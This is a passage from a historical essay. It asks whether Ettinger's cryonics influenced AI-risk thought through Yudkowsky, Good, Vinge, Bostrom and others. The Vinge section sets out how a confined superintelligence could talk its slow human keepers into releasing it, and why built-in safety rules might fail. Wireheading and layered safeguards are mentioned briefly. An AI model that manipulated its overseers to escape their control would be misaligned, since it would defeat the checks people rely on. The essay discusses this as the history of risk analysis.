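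Yudkowsky's first doubts came from an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against molecular machines, and some proposed impregnable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they could observe every bit. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that he realized only then that humanity might not survive. Until this debate, Yudkowsky, like Ettinger, had worried about individual deaths. The new worry came through Drexler's technology, which is a reason to count Drexler as a larger influence on him than Ettinger.

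Yudkowsky's first response was to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, which he admits he had already planned to do. At a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute in May 2000, he discussed starting an organization with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and in July he formed the Singularity Institute.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not become selfish or rebellious merely because humans are, since evolution gave people those traits and a machine would not automatically have them. It would not automatically be kind either, so he proposed making friendliness its highest goal and having every other goal serve that one. The AI would treat what its programmers told it about friendliness as evidence about the right goal. Because that evidence might be wrong, the AI would have a reason to accept corrections. He also discussed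 "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward, and the danger that a subgoal might displace the goal it was supposed to serve. Ettinger's writing about thinking computers contains no comparable arguments about how to design a mind.

Yudkowsky later decided that even this work had begun from a mistake, and he tells the story in the essays collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". He had once believed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. When he began to ask what would happen if there were no such morality to discover, he first treated this as a problem for a backup plan. He didn't accept until the early 2000s that a powerful optimizer would pursue whatever goal it had, and that his original project could have killed everyone. By this account, he changed his mind by finding faults in his own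 reasoning. The list gave him opponents and an audience, which are useful for finding such faults, but he doesn't credit it with the conclusion.

### Yudkowsky's case for cryonics

Yudkowsky remained a cryonicist after he stopped trying to hurry the development of AI. In *You Only Live Twice* (2008), he argued that patients are not really dead when doctors give up on them, and compared freezing a brain to overwriting a hard drive. Overwriting may leave traces that a specialist can read, he reasoned, so burning the drive is a safer way to destroy the data. Freezing somebody carefully, he wrote, "is not a secure way to erase a person". One commenter replied that a microscope cannot recover the order of overwritten bits, and another asked for positive evidence that memory survives. These objections were fair, because the analogy can't establish whether a particular brain has kept its information.

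He also argued that the revived patient would be the same person, because physics gives atoms no individual identity and so it makes no sense to ask whether a rebuilt brain has the original ones. On this he was closer to More than to Ettinger. He also differed from Ettinger about selfishness. He had met only one or two "selfish" cryonicists in the style of Ayn Rand, and thought most wanted everyone to sign up. For him cryonics expressed the belief that no one's death is acceptable, and he wrote that his own brother had not been frozen. In *Normal Cryonics* (2010) he went further and called parents "lousy" if they could afford to sign up their children but didn't.

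Ettinger's name appears in neither essay. Yudkowsky had signed up with the Cryonics Institute, which Ettinger founded, but he said he chose it for its price, $120 a year plus $180 for life insurance. He still used Extropian vocabulary such as "cryocrastinating". When Ettinger was frozen in 2011, readers of Yudkowsky's website LessWrong paid tribute to him in *Robert Ettinger, founder of cryonics, now CIs 106th patient* (2011). One hoped to congratulate him in person, and another thought he would deserve to feel "extremely smug" if he woke up. They honoured him for cryonics without connecting him with AI.

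### The Extropians divide

In January 2026 More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist artist and longtime member of the list, met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose reporter openly supports the pro-AI side, describes the debate as a revival of arguments from the 1990s.

Max More stressed the danger of doing without advanced AI, saying that everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent it. Yudkowsky stood by the claim in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's language models well enough to know why they act as they do, so a superintelligence built by the same methods would kill everyone. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data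 centres in countries that refuse to comply. He would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

Yudkowsky's opponents preferred several imperfect safeguards, on the "Swiss cheese" principle that one layer covers the holes in another. This has the same weakness as Drexler's bridge cables, because a superintelligence looking for a way through all the layers might find one. But Yudkowsky's treaty also has to work, and it could start a war. Vita-More said the participants were "not aligned," though they were good people who had known one another for decades.

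Yudkowsky has not given up the hopes he shared with the Extropians. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he writes that he spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible, and that he and Soares still "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures". He rejects the idea that people must have the benefits of such AI now or never. In an early 2025 interview, published in Faggella's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, he also discussed making humans more intelligent as a safer route. At the 2026 debate, though, he remained sceptical that people could protect themselves by merging with AI.

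Cryonics gives Yudkowsky an answer to More's argument from old age. Randall noted in *Martin Randall's Shortform* in early 2025 that Yudkowsky had become quieter about cryonics as his fear of AI grew, but still recommended it over racing to build AI. If frozen patients can wait, deaths caused by delaying AI need not be final. Drexler had told cryonicists much the same about nanotechnology forty years earlier, and both relied on Ettinger's original point that a frozen patient can wait indefinitely. Ettinger's own reasoning comes closest to the present dispute about AI here, although Yudkowsky could have learned that point from almost any cryonicist.

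The reply holds only if cryonics works, and AI could raise or lower the odds of that. A cryonics organization with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and an 82 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If AI made revival possible in 20 years instead of a hundred, it would improve a patient's chances as long as humanity had a better than 45 per cent chance of surviving the AI. Yudkowsky puts that chance far lower, so on his view signing up for cryonics is worthwhile only if people also stop the race.

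## The case that the ideas about AI came from elsewhere

Cryonicists may find it easier than other people to wait for AI, but that doesn't give them a reason to fear it. The reason Bostrom and Yudkowsky give for fearing AI predates organized cryonics. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, stated it three years before Ettinger printed *The Prospect of Immortality*.

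### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" will clearly follow. He thought this might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He had described both the danger and the problem that Yudkowsky later worked on, which is how to give a machine the right goal. By then, Ettinger had published little about freezing beyond a short story.

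Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it could design a better successor, which would be a better designer still and could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

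This reasoning supports the claim that each machine can improve on the last, but it doesn't show by how much. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by *g*, and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed *g*/(1 − *r*), which is 2*g* when *r* is one half. Ability grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more, but Good's definition doesn't determine *r*. He also thought, too optimistically, that somebody would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century.

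Good could hardly have taken the idea from Ettinger. Good's note on the paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, dates it to talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and a first draft in April 1963, before Ettinger had a commercial publisher. Even if Good had seen Ettinger's private printing of 1962, he had already made the argument in 1959.

Good did acknowledge science fiction as a source. He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside the genre, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Ettinger's interest in freezing also began with a magazine story, and Yudkowsky learned his optimism about technology from a science fiction writer. Some of the resemblance between cryonicists and people who worry about AI may simply come from both groups reading science fiction.

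### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, whose prediction the Extropians debated in 1998, was also a science fiction writer. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* as his first in print on the singularity. He developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he described four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

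Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". A machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that nobody could prevent the runaway, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

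Vinge then argued against Drexler's proposal to confine such machines and examine their results before using them. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. If one of them spends ten minutes considering a suggestion, the prisoner has about 19 years to prepare the next. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. This second argument is weaker because it assumes that safety always reduces ability and that nobody can enforce a common standard, and Vinge gave little evidence for either.

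Vinge also distinguished a mind that is merely fast from one that is better. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without one human insight. He called the fast kind "weakly superhuman" and thought most speculation went wrong by considering only that kind.

One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was improving people, which was also Ettinger's programme. Vinge had hoped this route would be safer than AI, but he came to doubt it. Humans have evolved over millions of years to be hostile to competitors, and he thought a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than an enhanced human. He also discussed immortality, arguing that a mind that never grows would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. There he cites physicists and the novelist Larry Niven, and none of his thirty sources is by Ettinger. He does mention Charles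 Platt, who later assessed Ettinger's career, for pointing out that AI enthusiasts had been making predictions like Vinge's for thirty years.

Vinge was replying to Drexler, who had read Ettinger, so defenders of Ettinger's influence can argue that the ideas passed from one to the next. But Vinge was addressing Drexler's proposals for controlling AI, and Drexler had found nothing on that subject in Ettinger's books.

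*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from Yudkowsky's own institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the ideas to the same sources. It begins with Good's 1965 proposal and credits later authors, including Vinge, with the name "singularity". No such direct citations link Ettinger to any of these arguments.

### Where Bostrom put Ettinger

Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanist thought divides the credit in much the same way. He says Ettinger launched cryonic suspension and explains the argument for it fairly and at some length. He gives *Man into Superman* one sentence, as a continuation of a tradition that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal had started in the 1920s. Haldane had predicted that genetics would make people healthier and cleverer, and Bernal had speculated about bionic implants. In his discussion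 of thinking machines, Bostrom covers Turing, Good, Vinge and Moravec, and says Good was the first to clearly state the idea of a singularity through self-improving machines. He doesn't mention Ettinger there, even though Ettinger had predicted in *The Prospect of Immortality* that computers would really think.

Bostrom had a motive to play down Ettinger's influence. His World Transhumanist Association was seeking academic respectability, and philosophers such as Bacon and Condorcet were more useful ancestors than a man known for freezing the dead. He admits in the history that cryonics had gained a reputation as a macabre scam. But he discusses both Ettinger and cryonics openly, so embarrassment is a poor explanation for leaving Ettinger out of the pages on AI. A simpler explanation is that Bostrom found no argument about AI to credit to him.

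### Huxley, Esfandiary and Cooper

The hope of improving humanity also had sources besides Ettinger. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who later renamed himself FM-2030, taught in New York in the 1960s and gathered a group of optimists called the UpWingers. According to Wikipedia's *Transhumanism*, he began in 1966 to call people "transhuman" if their technology and way of life were transitional to something posthuman. Ettinger's *Man into Superman* came out six years later. The same article says that the first people to call themselves transhumanists met in the early 1980s at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Esfandiary lectured. Max More could have drawn on several thinkers, and he names Esfandiary among his forerunners.

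Esfandiary wasn't wholly independent of cryonics. Bostrom quotes a passage in which Esfandiary lists "cryonologists" alongside geneticists and astronomers as revolutionaries of his time. By then, cryonics was apparently well enough known for other futurists to count Ettinger's movement as part of theirs.

Cooper's case raises the harder question of whether cryonics itself needed Ettinger. In *Immortality*, published under the name Nathan Duhring, Cooper (1962) describes how he reached the idea. His discussion group had moved on from the Great Books to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener had written that "We are not the stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves." Cooper concluded that if a person is a pattern, somebody might one day transmit that pattern into another body, perhaps one of metal and plastic, and that people who died before then could be kept cold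 until it was possible.

Cooper was therefore closer than Ettinger to what most Extropians later believed about the mind. He imagined that a person could make a robot copy of himself and compare notes with it before deciding which way to live. He accepted Wiener's point that two such copies would gradually become different individuals. For anyone looking for an early cryonicist who anticipated uploading, Cooper is probably the best place to start.

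Cooper's practical advice was much worse. He recommended slow freezing and burial in permafrost, partly because he trusted the ground more than the electricity supply. He gave about 20 degrees Fahrenheit, or −7 °C, as the best storage temperature, but some of the water in tissue is still liquid at that temperature, so a body would slowly decay. Early cryonicists would have had to correct this for the plan to work even on Cooper's own assumptions.

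Biostasis' *Ev Cooper's cryonics classic published online* reports that few cryonicists today, if any, can trace their interest to Cooper. His society lost influence after Bedford's freezing, and by 1970 he had left. His former wife said he was burnt out and no longer expected cryonics to become workable in his lifetime. He was lost at sea in 1982. Cooper discusses Isaac Asimov's robot stories with great admiration, but the book Asimov recommended to Doubleday was Ettinger's.

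But Cooper's society did bring cryonicists together, and several later societies grew out of it. Cooper's book is good evidence that somebody would have proposed freezing the dead in the 1960s without Ettinger. It's much less clear that anyone else would have persuaded as many readers, or stayed to run an organization for decades.

### Ettinger's case against uploading

Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, says that the movement's core argument is that the mind can be reduced to information. If that is the core argument, Ettinger rejected it, even though the movement counts him as a founder.

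Ettinger worked out his objections in *Youniverse*, a late book of philosophy, and defended them on CryoNet, an email list for cryonicists. Prisco, who read the draft, reports in *Youniverse, by Robert Ettinger (Sneak Preview)* (2004) that Ettinger asked of various cases, "Are you still you?" His answer was definitely yes for someone who wakes up after surgery, but probably no for someone whose scanned memories run on a computer two centuries later.

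Ettinger doubted that a computer copy of a person would feel anything, and he separately doubted that it would be the same person. On feeling, he argued that people know a biological brain can be conscious but can only assume that a computer can. He thought consciousness depends on a "self-circuit", his placeholder name for whatever combination of information and living tissue produces and holds it. Nobody has found this circuit. In his view, a program might reproduce all the information in a brain and still not feel anything because it lacked the circuit.

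Ettinger attacked a principle that defenders of uploading often use, the "identity of indiscernibles", which holds that two things are really one if nobody can tell them apart by any criterion. In a CryoNet message that Biostasis' *Down with uploading* quotes, he replied that the principle is useless because two things are always distinguishable. A copy differs from its original at least in location, material and history, so nobody could use the principle to prove that the copy is the original, even if its memories and character matched perfectly.

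Pattern theorists, who identify a person with a pattern of information, can give up that principle and keep their conclusion by saying that differences of place and material don't matter to survival. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* calls the patterning of neural circuits the seat of the self, and imagines grandchildren who wonder why their grandparents refused to be scanned. Prisco likewise says that if two copies of his mind were running, both would be continuations of him. But two copies can lead different lives, so they aren't the same person and can't both be strictly identical with the original. Prisco therefore has to say that survival can branch, which is coherent but further from what most people want when they hope to live.

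Prisco also complained that Ettinger applied his standard of proof too strictly. Nobody can prove they will wake up tomorrow, Prisco argued, but people plan for it. The comparison is only partly fair, because people have woken up on many mornings and no one has woken up as a program. A more serious problem for Ettinger is that if his surgeon-machines had to replace almost all the material in a badly damaged brain, the revived patient would be nearly a copy too. The patient would at least have a living brain, which answers Ettinger's doubt about feeling but doesn't settle whether the patient is the same person.

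Experiments may never settle whether an upload would be the same person as the original, because an upload with a man's memories would say that it was him whether or not Ettinger was right. Biostasis recommends modesty, since uploading may one day work technically while the arguments about identity continue. Philosophers still question both whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Wang's *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* argues that an upload without consciousness would be pointless, and that a conscious one would be somebody else. Fight Aging!'s *A Copy of the Self* describes cryonicists themselves as divided.

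Winston Duke, writing in *Reason*, read *Man into Superman* as accepting the transfer of a mind. If he was right, Ettinger may have changed his view over the years. But the only sentence Duke quotes in support, the one about "pure mind", begins with "We may imagine", which raises a possibility without committing Ettinger to it. The sentence also mentions neither a computer nor a copy. Duke may have been thinking of other passages, but this one doesn't establish that Ettinger ever accepted uploading.

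These disagreements were more about the Extropians' theory of the mind than about their later fear of AI. Good's machine doesn't need to feel anything to design a better machine, and Ettinger expected intelligence without consciousness. He could have accepted every step of the argument for an intelligence explosion, but there is no sign that he contributed any of them.

### The critics' family tree

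Some critics trace today's AI projects to eugenics. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published their case in 2024, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, uses it to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres divide modern eugenics into two waves, starting with Francis Galton's work after Darwin, and connect it to AGI through transhumanism. They conclude that researchers should build systems with well-defined and limited purposes.

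Ettinger isn't essential to this family tree. Globaia's outline of the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, passing over both of his books. The critics could have cited him to support their case, given the eugenic strain in *The Prospect of Immortality* and his view that human beings are badly designed. But Huxley suits their argument better because he supplied the word and was a prominent eugenicist.

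In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about whether to build advanced AI, but both expect it to decide humanity's future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, even though many effective altruists accept the arguments about AI risk and reject transhumanism. Torres and Yudkowsky have opposite opinions of transhumanism, yet Torres has called for a moratorium on AI research, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

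It's also a mistake to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. Thelot comes close to this in *The AI Apocalypse*, finding warnings about AI more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than relevant to policy. Warnings that come from anxiety can still be correct. Whether Good's machines would keep improving depends on how quickly the gains shrink, not on any fact about Good, Galton or Ettinger.

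Gebru and Torres have a better defence than Thelot because they are writing mainly about motives, and explaining why people want AGI requires asking where the wish came from. Origins can also affect how much weight to give to agreement. If people joined a group because they hoped technology would make them immortal, they would be likely to expect superintelligence anyway, so their agreement about it is weak evidence. Their agreement that it's dangerous deserves more weight, since many of them had hoped for the opposite.

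### Arguments and people

The two views of Ettinger's influence differ partly over whether to trace influence through arguments or through people. Good's arguments passed to Vinge and then to Yudkowsky, each of whom cited his predecessors, and Ettinger was not one of them. But readers of Ettinger founded or joined cryonics groups, cryonicists helped create the Extropians list, and members of the list started institutes to study AI. Someone can accept both accounts and still disagree about which one shows a line of influence.

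They also disagree about whether the arguments would have spread without that community. Good published in a computing series and Vinge spoke at a NASA symposium, so both could get into print without cryonicists' help. The philosopher John Leslie also warned the public in a 1996 book on human extinction, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in a widely discussed magazine article that people should give up some research on AI, nanotechnology and genetics.

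But Good had complained in the 1960s that hardly anyone outside science fiction took up his point, and academics did little with it for decades. The Extropians argued about it for years, and Bostrom recalled that the best online discussions at the time were in some respects far ahead of books and journals. The early research institutes came from the Extropians' mailing list, although Joy's article had a much larger audience.
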